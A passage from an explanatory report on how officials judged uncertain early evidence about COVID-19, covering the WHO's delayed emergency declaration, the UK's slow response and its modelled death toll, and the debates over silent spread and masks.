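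The estimate would be too high if infected people were likelier than average to fly, either because the virus had mostly infected wealthier people, who fly more, or because some patients had travelled to seek treatment. It would be too low if some infected residents had returned home before falling ill, or if other countries had missed infected travellers. Foreign visitors had also spent less time in Wuhan than residents and so had a lower risk of infection, which would make the true number higher. The estimate covered only people ill enough to need hospital care.

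But these errors would have had to be very large for the official count to be plausible. With 41 cases in Wuhan, the expected number abroad was 41/576, or about 0.07, and the chance of three or more was about 1 in 19,000. With the Imperial estimate of 1,723 cases, the chance was more than half. Three or more cases abroad were therefore about 10,000 times as probable under the Imperial estimate as under the official count. That ratio assumes that infected people flew as often as everyone else. They would have had to fly about 42 times as often for an outbreak of 41 cases to typically produce three cases abroad.

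Imai and colleagues did not estimate how the virus spread. They wrote only that, given experience with SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, self-sustaining human-to-human transmission "should not be ruled out". But contact with animals alone would have been hard pressed to explain more than a thousand serious cases, especially as none of the travellers had visited the seafood market. They recommended a modest step, which was to test everyone in hospital with pneumonia or severe respiratory disease in Wuhan and other well-connected Chinese cities.

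By 22 January China had confirmed 440 cases, ten times as many as a week earlier, and other countries had found seven cases in people who fell ill by 18 January. *Report 2* (2020), the team's update, raised the estimate to 4,000 people with symptoms by 18 January, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. It cautioned that this did not show that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because there were few cases abroad and reporting delays were long.

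On 31 January, Medical Xpress' *Modelling study estimates spread of 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) reported a much larger estimate from a study in *The Lancet* of up to 75,800 infections in Wuhan by 25 January. This doesn't contradict the Imperial figures, because it is for a later date and includes everyone with the virus, even people who would never see a doctor.

### The committee's split

The WHO's emergency committee first met by teleconference on 22 January and could not agree. That day Chinese authorities announced that they would close Wuhan's public transport and bar residents from leaving, and Tedros called the committee back for 23 January to consider the news. By the account that the WHO (2020) published afterwards, members now heard the following:

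- China had confirmed 557 cases, of whom 17 had died. (The WHO gave this as 4%, but it is 3%.) About a quarter of confirmed cases were severe.
- The virus had reached a fourth generation of cases in Wuhan, meaning that it had passed from person to person three times in a row. There were also second-generation cases outside the city.
- A preliminary estimate put the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, between 1.4 and 2.5. An outbreak grows whenever this number is above 1.
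- Japan, South Korea and Thailand had confirmed cases, and Singapore had a possible one.

Several members still thought it too early for a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature". Didier Houssin, the committee's chair, said half of the members favoured a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Tedros did not declare a PHEIC.

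In the Panel's view, the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The three tests in the Regulations support this, because the virus was new and had infected health workers, travellers had carried it to at least four other countries, and no country could contain it alone. The committee had all of these facts when it met, so this judgement does not rely on hindsight.

Still, the members who wanted to wait had some good reasons. The WHO's account lists travellers with the virus in other countries at that point but no onward spread there, whereas by 30 January at least four countries outside China had reported human-to-human transmission. The lockdown had only just begun, and nobody knew whether it would work. The Regulations gave members little help in deciding what counted as extraordinary. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the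 COVID-19 pandemic?*, studied 101 committee statements and concluded that the WHO still needs a standard interpretation of the criteria. The committee still advised all countries to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, and it offered to meet again within ten days.

Waiting was still an underreaction, though it probably did little harm. Because the reproduction number was above 1, each week of delay left more cases to contain. The members' uncertainty about how far the virus had spread was partly a reason to act, since the official count was more likely to be too low than too high. They seem to have given the most weight to the size of the only step available, and they proposed that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

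Tedros then travelled to Beijing and met China's leader, Xi Jinping, on 28 January. On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one. By then there were 98 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee recommended no travel restrictions and asked countries to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China", according to the text reproduced by UNFPA, the UN's population agency. That phrase suggests that members worried about how China would react to the declaration, but it doesn't show that this worry had delayed them.

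The eight-day delay may not have mattered much. Most governments did little even after 30 January, and the Panel called February a "lost month". Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Panel, said the world might have ended up in much the same place with an earlier alarm, given how little countries did (Medical Xpress, 2021).

### Evidence that did not exist and evidence that officials held back

In January, nobody yet had some of the facts that decision-makers needed. Nobody knew how deadly the virus was, because the mild cases had not been counted. The share of infected people who never developed symptoms, which later reviews put at 17% to 20% on average, was also unknown. A fully open government could not have supplied these facts, but faster and wider testing would have produced them sooner.

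Other evidence existed but took days to leave Wuhan or Beijing. The genome is the clearest example. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced it by 2 January, but it was not made public until 11 January. The WHO published its first test protocol two days later, so a release on 2 January might have brought other countries a test more than a week earlier. The laboratories had told hospitals about a new coronavirus in late December, but the WHO announced China's "preliminary determination" only on 9 January. Li Wenliang was in hospital with symptoms by 12 January, eight days before officials confirmed that medical staff had caught the virus.

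Some evidence had also been collected but not put together. Two later studies found that only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases had links to the market. Investigators could have learned this from patients early on, and it would have weakened the idea that closing the market would end the outbreak.

The delays are better documented than the motives for them. The police reprimand was deliberate, and a doctor who saw it would have hesitated to send another warning. The slow release of the genome may reflect secrecy, ordinary scientific caution or both. The Congressional Research Service notes that China acted much faster than it had with SARS, but the service's chronology gives little sign that China's top leaders treated containment as a high priority before 20 January. In an interim report, the Panel found that local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully after the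 first cases, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. Wuhan had few limits on movement until the lockdown of 23 January, and by then many residents had travelled elsewhere in China or abroad.

Withheld evidence explains the hesitation in early and mid-January better than it explains the committee's hesitation. By 22 January, China had confirmed human-to-human transmission, other countries had the genome, and the Imperial estimate had been public for five days. Committee members disagreed about whether the evidence they had was enough.

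### How the alarm rules have changed

The WHO's member states amended the Regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (Quick News Africa, *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness*, 2025). They created a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of PHEIC for events that spread widely in many countries, overwhelm health systems and cause severe social and economic disruption, or are likely to. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it.

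In January 2020, the committee asked for an alert level below a PHEIC, for evidence that was worrying but incomplete. The amendments instead added a level above it. That level might have helped in March 2020, when the WHO was looking for a stronger word than "emergency", but an official with a few hundred cases and a divided committee must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to raise the first alarm.

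Practice has changed more than the text. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before any committee had met, which the WHO (2026) described as a first. The Congo had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Announcing the decision in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (WHO, 2026), Tedros acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of cases. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travellers with no apparent link had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. From this the WHO inferred a potentially much larger outbreak, much as the Imperial team had done from three travellers in 2020, and this time the uncertainty did not delay the alarm. The committee met on 19 May and agreed.

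The decision was easier than the one in 2020, because everyone already knew that Ebola viruses spread between people and often kill. The early alarm did not end the outbreak, and the WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November. The virus had circulated undetected for some time, in a conflict zone and with no approved vaccine, so these numbers can't show whether the speed of the declaration saved lives.

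The rules on sharing evidence are still incomplete. Member states adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, but it cannot open for signature until they finish an annex on the rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In November 2026 they were aiming to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

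## February and March 2020: the alarm was sounded and little was done

When Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, the WHO's committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing in proportion to the risk. A minority of governments began to do this, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case. Most took no concerted action until March. On 4 February Tedros told member states that there were 20,471 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries. By 11 March, when the WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic, there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

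### The lost month

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February a "lost month" and gave two reasons for the inaction. Most governments did not appreciate the threat well enough or know how to respond to it. And because nobody was certain how bad the disease would be, "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than public health measures. Governments that failed to appreciate the threat misjudged its probability. But even officials who had the probability right could wrongly treat waiting as the less burdensome choice.

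The form of the alarm may also have contributed to the slow response. A PHEIC was the highest alert the WHO could issue, but the Panel found that many governments apparently did not understand this. They waited for the word "pandemic", which the International Health Regulations neither use nor define. The Panel also thought that the Regulations put more emphasis on what countries should not do, such as restricting travel, than on what they should do.

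The Panel compared the policies of 28 countries, chosen to include the best, worst and median outcomes in deaths per 100,000 people. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam chose aggressive containment. They found cases quickly, traced contacts and provided places to isolate. They acted early to gain time while they learned from other countries, especially from the lockdown in Wuhan. Many other countries tried to contain the virus but were inconsistent, and often imposed lockdowns only when their hospitals were nearly full. The countries with the worst results had uncoordinated policies and leaders who dismissed the scientific evidence and delayed.

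This comparison suggests that early action helped, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to it. The reviewers knew how each country had fared when they described its policy, so hindsight could easily have influenced their use of words like "denied" and "delayed". Five of the six containment countries are in East or South-East Asia, where SARS had led governments to build clear chains of command for outbreaks, and the sixth is a remote island nation. Lawrence Gostin, a global health law scholar at Georgetown University, complained that the Panel failed to assign blame, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021).

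A comparison within China avoids some of these problems. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in Harvard Gazette's *Public urged to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests* (2020) that Guangzhou introduced controls early in its epidemic and that its peak need for intensive-care beds was one-hundredth of Wuhan's.

### The arithmetic of delay

An epidemic that grows exponentially can produce a hundredfold difference in a few weeks. If cases double every T days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/T). Early data from Wuhan suggested a doubling time of 7.4 days, but later estimates for many countries were closer to three. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, used deaths in England and Wales, which depend less on testing than case counts do, and estimated a growth rate of 0.254 a day. This gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.254, or about 2.7 days.

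| Doubling time | One week's delay | Two weeks' delay | Four weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 days | × 1.9 | × 3.7 | × 14 |
| 3 days | × 5 | × 25 | × 650 |
| 2.7 days | × 6 | × 35 | × 1,200 |

The last column is an upper limit, since people become more careful as they see others fall ill. Still, an official who believed the Wuhan figure would have expected a two-week delay to do about a seventh of the damage it does at a three-day doubling time. At the three-day rate, Guangzhou's hundredfold advantage corresponds to about 20 days of growth.

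Officials also saw the growth late. In Wuhan, the number of critically ill patients peaked three and a half to four weeks after the controls began. On the worst day, the city had about 2.8 critical cases per 10,000 adults, roughly the number of intensive-care beds the United States had per 10,000 adults. If a government waited for its hospitals to fill before acting, they would therefore keep filling for most of another month.

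As an epidemic grows, the threshold for action, F/(F+M), also rises. M, the harm that action would prevent, shrinks with each week of waiting because some of that harm becomes unavoidable. F, the harm done by acting on a false alarm, grows because a government that could have managed with testing and contact tracing now needs to close schools and businesses. The threshold is therefore lowest at the start, when the evidence is weakest.

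### Cases that nobody was testing for

In the United States, a shortage of tests hid the growth of the outbreak. The CDC began sending test kits to state laboratories in early February, but a faulty component made many of them unreliable. Other laboratories could not readily use their own tests until the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules on 29 February. For most of February, the CDC's criteria also largely limited testing to people with symptoms who had recently been in China or in contact with a known case.

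On 26 February the CDC confirmed that a Californian who had neither travelled nor met a known patient was infected. The hospital said that it had asked for a test days earlier but that the patient had not met the criteria for testing. The same day, President Trump said that the country had 15 cases and that the number would soon be close to zero.

Many countries made the same mistake. The Panel notes that most known cases outside China in late January were in people who had been there, partly because officials tested only people with symptoms who had recently come from Wuhan. Under that rule, a lack of detected local cases was as uninformative as the lack of "clear evidence" of transmission had been in mid-January.

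On 11 March, Lipsitch said that every place in the country either knew it had many cases or "we haven't looked", and that it was not too early to assume that the places that hadn't looked had many too (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Coronavirus (COVID-19): Press Conference with Marc Lipsitch, 03/11/20*, 2020). Testing hospital patients with pneumonia, as Imai and colleagues had recommended for Chinese cities in January, would have been a cheap way to find out.

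### Britain in February

The United Kingdom is the best-documented national case because a public inquiry took sworn evidence from the people who ran the government. Lee Cain, Boris Johnson's director of communications, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Covid started "from a pretty low base" among the concerns of the prime minister's office. Brexit, a cabinet reshuffle, 5G networks and the HS2 railway were competing for attention.

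For ten days in mid-February, Johnson's office gave him no updates on the virus. openDemocracy reported that Martin Reynolds, who ran his private office, could not recall why, was "happy to accept it was half-term", and said he probably should have done more. By 27 February the government's scientific advisers had discussed a "reasonable worst case" in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected, up to 500,000 people, died. Johnson first chaired the government's emergency committee on the virus on 2 March.

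On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on the decisions of the UK's four governments. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes their response as "too little, too late". Testing and surveillance were so limited that ministers did not realise how far the virus had spread. The health department gave them misleading assurances, and many people believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic. It was not clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously thought. Advisory measures followed on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

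The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake. It concluded that the loss of life would have been unacceptable without a lockdown, but that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It attributed both the deaths and the severity of the lockdown to the initial delay in acting.

### The 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most quoted number is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. It comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, which works roughly as follows:

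1. The model divides the population of each of England's seven health service regions by age and treats care homes separately. People move from susceptible to infected, then to infectious, and then to recovery, hospital or death.
2. The rate of transmission changes over time in straight-line segments, which join on the dates of important policy changes.
3. A statistical procedure finds the values that best reproduce the data on deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, swab tests and antibody surveys.
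4. The modellers then move the date of the lockdown, run the epidemic again and compare the deaths.

With the actual dates, the model gives 48,600 deaths in the first wave. With a lockdown a week earlier it gives 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and with one a week later, 132,800. Knock and colleagues cautioned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought the autumn restrictions forward.

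*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a separate model and found a larger effect. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer confirmed cases and 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35. Locking down two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93%. Both reductions in cases are consistent with cases doubling about every 3.6 days, so the result mostly reflects exponential growth during the delay.

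Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation partly agreed. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling "has established" the reduction. It had also learned from Neil Ferguson, who gave the Inquiry the evidence, that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well. The executive summary had attributed the figure to moving the mandatory lockdown alone.

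The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

The deeper dispute is over whether infections were already falling before 23 March. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model to test the conclusion that only full lockdowns had brought the reproduction number below 1. The simplest version of the original has 684 states for each region, and they argued that so much detail adds assumptions that are hard to check. For example, if transmission in a model can change course only on policy dates, researchers may attribute to a policy a change that people had already made themselves.

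Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, worked backwards from deaths to reconstruct when the fatal infections happened. Half of the people who died had caught the virus more than about 23 days before, and the full range of delays is known well enough to make this possible. In England, fatal infections peaked before the lockdown began. A study that asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had started put the peak slightly earlier. Wood and colleagues also point out that cases would rise before a lockdown and fall after it even if lockdowns did nothing, because governments use them as a last resort while cases are rising, and every wave eventually ends.

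Their reconstruction is good evidence that the mandatory lockdown was not solely responsible for reversing the first wave, but much weaker evidence against acting earlier. If voluntary measures and people's own caution were enough to make infections fall, taking the same steps a week sooner would also have prevented many deaths, and Ferguson's counterfactual moved those steps earlier too. The figure of 23,000 is uncertain by many thousands, and it estimates the deaths from delaying the whole package, not just the lockdown.

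### Ioannidis and Lipsitch

In the week that Britain moved towards lockdown, two epidemiologists argued in the health news outlet STAT about whether anyone knew enough to take such steps. Ioannidis (2020) wrote in *A fiasco in the making?* that the pandemic might be "a once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". Nobody had reliable data on how many people were infected, because no country had tested a representative random sample. The harms of long lockdowns were also unknown. In the closing lines, reprinted by MedicalBrief, Ioannidis asked for some data before the world decided to "jump off the cliff".

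Lipsitch (2020) replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the data were poor, noting that the United States had done fewer tests per person than almost any other rich country, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime.

Ioannidis thought the share of infected people who would die could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%. That range was reasonable in mid-March, and a random survey would have narrowed it. But getting the results would have taken at least two weeks, long enough for an unchecked epidemic doubling every three days to grow about 25-fold. Governments also didn't have to choose between acting and measuring, since they could close schools and begin a survey in the same week.

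Events settled some of the argument:

- As an illustration, Ioannidis supposed that 0.3% of infected Americans would die and that 1% of the population would catch the virus, which would mean about 10,000 deaths. The United States passed that number in early April.
- Knock and colleagues later estimated that about 1% of infected people in England died at the start of the first wave, and 0.63% in London, where the population is younger. This was within Ioannidis's range but well above his middle guess.
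- Lipsitch's assumption that many cases lay undetected was right, and so was the assumption that distancing would work. In England the reproduction number fell from 2.8 at the start to 0.68 in mid-April, although Wood and colleagues would credit the mandatory lockdown with less of that fall.
- Ioannidis was right that random surveys were both necessary and feasible. As late as 19 April, two biostatistics professors wrote in the *Guardian* that finding the true number of infections was "virtually impossible". Britain's statistics office and a research study soon did it by random sampling.

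It is harder to say whether the worst case of 500,000 deaths was realistic, because people changed their behaviour and so it never got a fair test. Wood and colleagues think that models of this kind predicted too many infections, because they left out most of the variation between people. Those with the most contacts, or the least resistance, catch a virus early and then stop spreading it, which slows the epidemic for everyone else. If λ measures this variation (λ approaches 1 when everyone is alike) and R₀ is the basic reproduction number, the share x of people who eventually become infected satisfies:

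x = 1 − [1 + (λ−1)R₀x]^(−1/(λ−1))

With R₀ at 2.8, the formula gives 86% for λ = 1.2, which represents the differences by age in the government advisers' models, and 49% for λ = 2.9, an estimate for England and Scotland. Scaling the worst case of 500,000 deaths in the same proportion gives a little under 300,000. This large correction would not have changed what officials should have done in February.

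Ioannidis's warning about costs has held up better than his illustration. Wood and colleagues start from a generous estimate that Britain's measures saved 300,000 lives, at ten years of life each, and put the cost at £1 trillion in borrowing and lost activity. That comes to about £333,000 per year of life, 11 times what the health service will normally pay for a new medicine. This probably overstates the cost of the measures, since frightened people staying at home would have caused much of the economic loss anyway. Still, it shows that F was not small for a lockdown, although it was small for the testing and tracing that most governments neglected in February.

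### How the public read the evidence

Much of the press was reassuring in February. Alexander's essay on prediction lists examples: Vox tweeted that the virus was not going to be a deadly pandemic, the Daily Beast called flu "the real threat", and the Washington Post warned against an aggressive government response. Investors were calm too. The US stock market was still setting records on 19 February and fell sharply only in the last week of the month.

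Some people outside public health took the threat more seriously. Alexander names the economist Robin Hanson, Bill Gates and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning under uncertainty. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called preparing a civic duty. On 6 February Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but still could be, and that officials should stop telling people not to worry.

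Piper's forecast was wrong but the advice was right, and Alexander's argument centres on this. Even the best forecasters did badly in mid-February, including the superforecasters who put the chance of 200,000 cases within a month at 3%. Alexander thinks the worse failure came afterwards, when people treated "probably not" as "no" and waited for proof. Journalists defended themselves by saying they had relayed what experts told them. Alexander replies that they should have asked how confident those experts were. With a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe, strict measures such as quarantine would have been worthwhile. By the threshold rule, this is correct if a miss was more than nine times as bad as a false alarm at 10%, or more than four times as bad at 20%.

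Alexander suggests that the people who warned early did not necessarily think a pandemic more likely than the experts did, but reacted better to the same odds. This is hard to check because hardly anyone wrote down a probability. The people who warned early may have thought a pandemic much more likely, in which case the experts did fail at prediction. The Panel's finding that governments failed to appreciate the threat supports this second explanation.

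Alexander's list of people who were right also dates from April, after the outcome was known, and it would look different if it included everyone who had sounded alarms over earlier outbreaks. Alexander acknowledges one such alarm, from 2014, when Tufekci warned about Ebola and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count that as a mistake, since the warning was about what might happen, and the threshold rule supports this view as long as such warnings lead to modest precautions.

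By late March the threat was sometimes exaggerated instead of played down. Wood and colleagues report that on 22 March a group of behavioural scientists advising the British government recommended "hard hitting emotional messaging" to make complacent people feel more threatened. In April a *Guardian* article compared Covid with the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans.

### The smoke-filled room

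At the end of February 2020, Jacob Falkovich's LessWrong post *Seeing the Smoke* argued that people were not preparing for COVID-19 because nobody around them seemed worried. It relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

Latané and Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, then fed smoke into the room through a wall vent. They watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone left to report it, and ended the experiment after six minutes. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to notice the smoke, shrug and carry on writing, only one of ten reported it.

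In a third version, three ordinary students sat together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in only three of the eight groups. Most students who did not report it had decided that there was no fire, and explained the smoke as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had taken the others' calm as evidence, though the others knew no more and were also judging by the calm around them.

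The groups were small, and the students were all men at one university, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The mechanism plausibly explains part of what happened in February 2020. A government that saw its neighbours doing little could take this as a sign that they had judged the risk to be low, when they were also waiting. Their inaction then amounted to one weak piece of evidence repeated many times. The comparison is weaker on the risks of acting, because a student who reported the smoke risked at most brief embarrassment, while a minister who closed schools over ten known cases would have had to answer for it if the outbreak had faded.

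## Spring 2020 onward: disputes over masks, silent spread and airborne spread

By late March 2020 most governments had decided to act, but their advice to the public depended on how the virus spread. Scientists disagreed about whether people without symptoms could pass it on, whether masks helped, and whether it could drift through the air in a room. On each point, health agencies started from a default belief, taken mostly from SARS or influenza, and expected anyone who disagreed to prove it wrong. They therefore kept that belief as long as the evidence against it was incomplete, even where there was little evidence for it.

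### Silent spread

SARS patients in 2003 were infectious late in their illness, which made it much easier to stop the disease by isolating the sick and tracing their contacts, according to *Field investigations of SARS-CoV-2-outbreaks in Germany by the Robert Koch Institute*. Most experts expected the new coronavirus to behave the same way.

On 27 January doctors in Munich diagnosed Germany's first case, a 33-year-old businessman. He had met a colleague from Shanghai on 20 and 21 January and fallen ill on 24 January. She had seemed healthy in Germany, felt ill on the flight home and tested positive on 26 January. Rothe, Schunk and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* that she had apparently infected him before she had symptoms. The New England Journal of Medicine published their letter on 30 January.

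The letter wrongly said the traveller had no symptoms in Germany. Rothe had not spoken to her and had relied on health officials' summary of a phone call. In longer interviews, officials learned that she had probably had mild symptoms during the visit. She had also been taking medicine to keep her fever down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

On 3 February the journal Science ran an article calling the letter flawed, and the next day a senior WHO official, Sylvie Briand, shared it on Twitter. Sweden's public health agency said the letter contained "major flaws and errors", the German broadcaster DW reported. Germany's national health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, more cautiously said it could not fully rule out symptomless spread in individual cases. An editor's note on Futurism's *Widened Spread* (2020) left out this caveat and concluded from the error that there were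 "no documented cases" of asymptomatic transmission.

The error didn't justify that conclusion. A traveller who mistakes mild symptoms for tiredness won't stay at home, and one whose medicine keeps her fever down will pass a temperature check, so the policies in use would have missed her either way. The letter also described two infections that had nothing to do with her symptoms, in colleagues of the businessman who had never met her. Furukawa, Brooks and Sobel (2020), in *Evidence Supporting Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a CDC review, counted these two as infections he had passed on before he fell ill. Germany had no community spread at the time, so he was the only likely source.

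Stronger evidence of silent spread came in the second week of February. Virologists found the same rare mutation in two patients from the Munich cluster, whose only known encounter was in the company cafeteria, when one passed the other a saltshaker. Neither had symptoms at the time. Merle Böhmer, a Bavarian epidemiologist who had doubted silent spread, reported the finding to the WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, but neither included it in its regular reports. This account comes from *How the world missed COVID-19’s silent spread*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Gulf News.

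Officials told the Times that the evidence was arriving in pieces and that a false alarm would have had severe consequences. Some feared that governments would give up on isolation and contact tracing if told these could not reliably contain the virus. Such worries were reasonable when deciding whether to close cities, but admitting that silent spread was possible would have carried far less risk. Agoritsa Baka, a senior EU doctor, said afterwards that officials should have told people that silent spread was happening but that nobody knew how common it was.

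Whether isolating the sick could end the epidemic depended on how much transmission happened before symptoms. Suppose every patient isolates perfectly from the moment symptoms begin, and a share θ of transmission happens before that. Each case then infects θR₀ others on average, so the outbreak still grows if θ is above 1/R₀, which is 40% when R₀ is 2.5. Furukawa and colleagues cite one model in which up to 13% of infections came from people who did not yet have symptoms, and another in which the share was between a third and a half. By early March a Hong Kong team had estimated it at 44%. Prompt isolation could have ended the epidemic at 13% but not at 44%, even if every patient had complied.

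The Diamond Princess, a cruise ship that Japan quarantined at Yokohama on 5 February with 3,711 people on board, offered a rare chance to measure infections directly. Testers first prioritized people with symptoms, and only 16% of those who tested positive before 13 February had none. After they tested more widely, people without symptoms made up about half of the 634 who had tested positive by 20 February.

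Some of these people would have fallen ill later. Mizumoto, Kagaya and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the asymptomatic proportion of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) cases*, had no records of who did, so they assumed an average of 6.4 days from infection to symptoms. They estimated that 17.9% of the people who tested positive would never have symptoms. Emery, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*, modelled the whole ship, including infected people whom the tests had missed. They estimated that 74% of those infected never had symptoms, a higher share than in most other studies.

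Emery and colleagues attributed 69% of transmission on the ship to people who never had symptoms, with an interval of 20% to 85%. They warned that the result depended on officials having quickly removed sick people. Their best evidence was indirect. If people who never had symptoms had hardly been infectious, each person who developed symptoms would have had to infect more than 20 others early in the outbreak, which is implausible even on a cruise ship.

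Even so, Mizumoto and colleagues wrote on 12 March that there was "no clear evidence" that asymptomatic people could transmit the virus. They meant people who never develop symptoms, not presymptomatic people, who develop them later. The difference matters to virologists, but an official deciding whether healthy-looking people should keep their distance can ignore it, because neither group knows it is infected. In June, the WHO's Maria Van Kerkhove still called asymptomatic transmission "very rare", and the agency had to explain that there had been a misunderstanding.

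### Masks

Masks on healthy people would have added little if the virus had spread only from people with symptoms, who could have stayed at home. In February and March 2020 the WHO and most Western health agencies advised healthy people not to wear masks. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying them, saying they were "NOT effective" for the general public and that health workers needed them.

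Hospitals were short of masks. That was a reason to ration them, but it didn't support the tweet's claim that masks were useless. Masks could plausibly have helped nurses more than shoppers, because nurses know how to wear them and spend all day near patients, but that would not make them worthless in a shop. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist, acknowledged in June that fear of a shortage had influenced the advice. Officials could have recommended cloth masks without reducing hospitals' supply, since hospitals didn't want them.

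There was little direct evidence on masks. British government advisers summarised some of it in EMG's *SARS CoV 2 in the hospital environment*. In one study of only 11 patients with ordinary coronaviruses, surgical masks significantly reduced the viral RNA in the patients' aerosols. Earlier randomised trials had mostly dealt with influenza, and many participants had not worn their masks consistently. On 6 April the WHO said there was no evidence that masks on healthy people in the community prevented infection.

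Three days later, in the BMJ, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and several colleagues argued that governments should encourage masks on the precautionary principle. The disease was killing people quickly, masks were cheap, and trials might never give a clean answer. They also cited a simple model in which masks reduce both what infected people breathe out and what others breathe in. If masks block a share e of the virus and a share p of people wear them, then:

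R = R₀(1 − ep)²

With R₀ at 2.4 and both e and p at 60%, R is 2.4 × 0.64², or 0.98, and the epidemic shrinks.

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, which holds that doctors should rely on systematic reviews of good trials where possible, had serious objections. Plausible treatments often fail, and some kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a randomised trial found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Laboratory tests show how well a fabric filters, but not how people use it over eight hours. Even a small harm adds up across a whole population. A pandemic is also an unusually good time to run a trial, because infections are common and results arrive quickly. In July 2020 Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who later criticised the UK Inquiry's modelling, complained that two decades of pandemic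 planning had left the value of masks uncertain.

They were right that trials were lacking, and governments should have run more. But officials applied this standard inconsistently. They wanted trials before accepting that masks helped, yet they warned without trial evidence that masks might create a false sense of security.

The trials that followed supported neither camp fully:

- In Denmark, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues randomly assigned about 6,000 people to receive surgical masks and advice to wear them, or no such advice. After a month 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the others had caught the virus. The result was compatible with anything from 46% lower odds of infection to 23% higher, and it measured protection for the wearer only.
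- In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in some villages and not in others, in a trial of more than 340,000 adults. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. Surgical masks had a clearer effect than cloth ones.
- In Norway, 8.9% of people whom researchers asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks reported respiratory symptoms, against 12.2% of the others. They knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported.

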